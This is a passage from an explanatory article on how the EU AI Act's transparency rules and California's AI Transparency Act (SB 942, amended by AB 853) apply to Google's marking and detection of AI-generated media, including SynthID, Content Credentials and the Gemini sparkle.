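A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies show that they comply. The Commission published a first draft in December 2025, based on the position that no single marking technique is sufficient. Under the draft, providers would combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark and offer a free way to check for their marks, and deepfakes would carry a common EU icon. Google's combination of SynthID, Content Credentials and a public Detector closely resembles the draft's measures for providers. The sparkle is Google's own symbol, so it would not count as a common icon.

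The law also covers some generators that have not adopted SynthID. The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its rules, but not from Article 50. A provider that breaks the article can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines give companies a reason to mark their output, but they can't stop someone from downloading an open model and deleting the code that adds the mark.

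### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is more specific about what a mark must contain. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. Google passes that threshold, since Pichai put the Gemini app's monthly users at more than 900 million. A later law, AB 853, delayed the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers.

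| Duty on the AI company | Google's measure for Omni | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio | SynthID mark and Content Credentials | Whether the required details survive editing |
| Offer users the option of a visible disclosure | Sparkle in the Gemini app, on by default | Whether a symbol without words is clear enough |
| Provide a free public detection tool | Gemini app and SynthID Detector | Sign-in, and limited access for other software |
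| Require licensees by contract to keep the hidden disclosure | Both systems on by default for cloud customers | What the contracts require |

The hidden disclosure must convey the company's name, the AI system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Content Credentials can hold all these details but are easy to lose. The SynthID mark is much harder to remove, but Google hasn't published what Omni's payload contains. If the payload includes an identifier that leads to the other details, the mark could meet both requirements. If it shows only that Google's AI was involved, the mark meets only the durability requirement, and Content Credentials meet only the requirement to convey the details.

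The law requires the company to offer a visible disclosure but doesn't require anyone to use it, so Google can let users turn the sparkle off. The disclosure must still identify the content as AI-generated in a way a reasonable person would understand and, where feasible, be very difficult to remove. The sparkle is weak on both counts, because many viewers may not know what it means and anyone can crop it out of the corner.

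Google's detection tools are free, but the law also requires companies to let people use such tools through an API, without visiting the company's website. Google offers its API only to selected businesses. The law permits reasonable limits on access to prevent demonstrable security risks, and Google could argue that unrestricted scanning would help people defeat the mark. It is also unclear whether the sign-in requirement is allowed, because the law generally forbids companies to collect personal information from people who use the tool. Simons' complaint about the Detector's accounts may therefore have some legal basis.

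Breaking these rules can cost a company $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state's attorney general or a lawyer for a city or county can bring the case.

AB 853 also addresses two of the weaknesses that critics of voluntary marking have pointed out. From 1 January 2027, websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't add the hidden disclosures. This could make unmarked open models harder to find in California, although people who already have one can keep using it. On cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028, manufacturers must let users add a provenance record to what they capture, and must turn the feature on by default. Google has already introduced signed photographs on Pixel phones, ahead of this requirement.

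The duties on large platforms also begin on 1 January 2027 and cover social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. They must tell users when the data reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. Where technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly stripping the data from uploads.

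YouTube already meets part of this, because it reads Content Credentials and can name the signer in the description. It would probably have to show more of the record and keep the record when it compresses a video. The rule could then preserve the history of the flood clip when the woman uploads it. It would do less for the neighbour's screen recording, which never had a record. Only the SynthID mark would remain in that file, and it is unclear whether a platform would have to look for the mark, since SynthID is Google's own system and not a standards body's specification.
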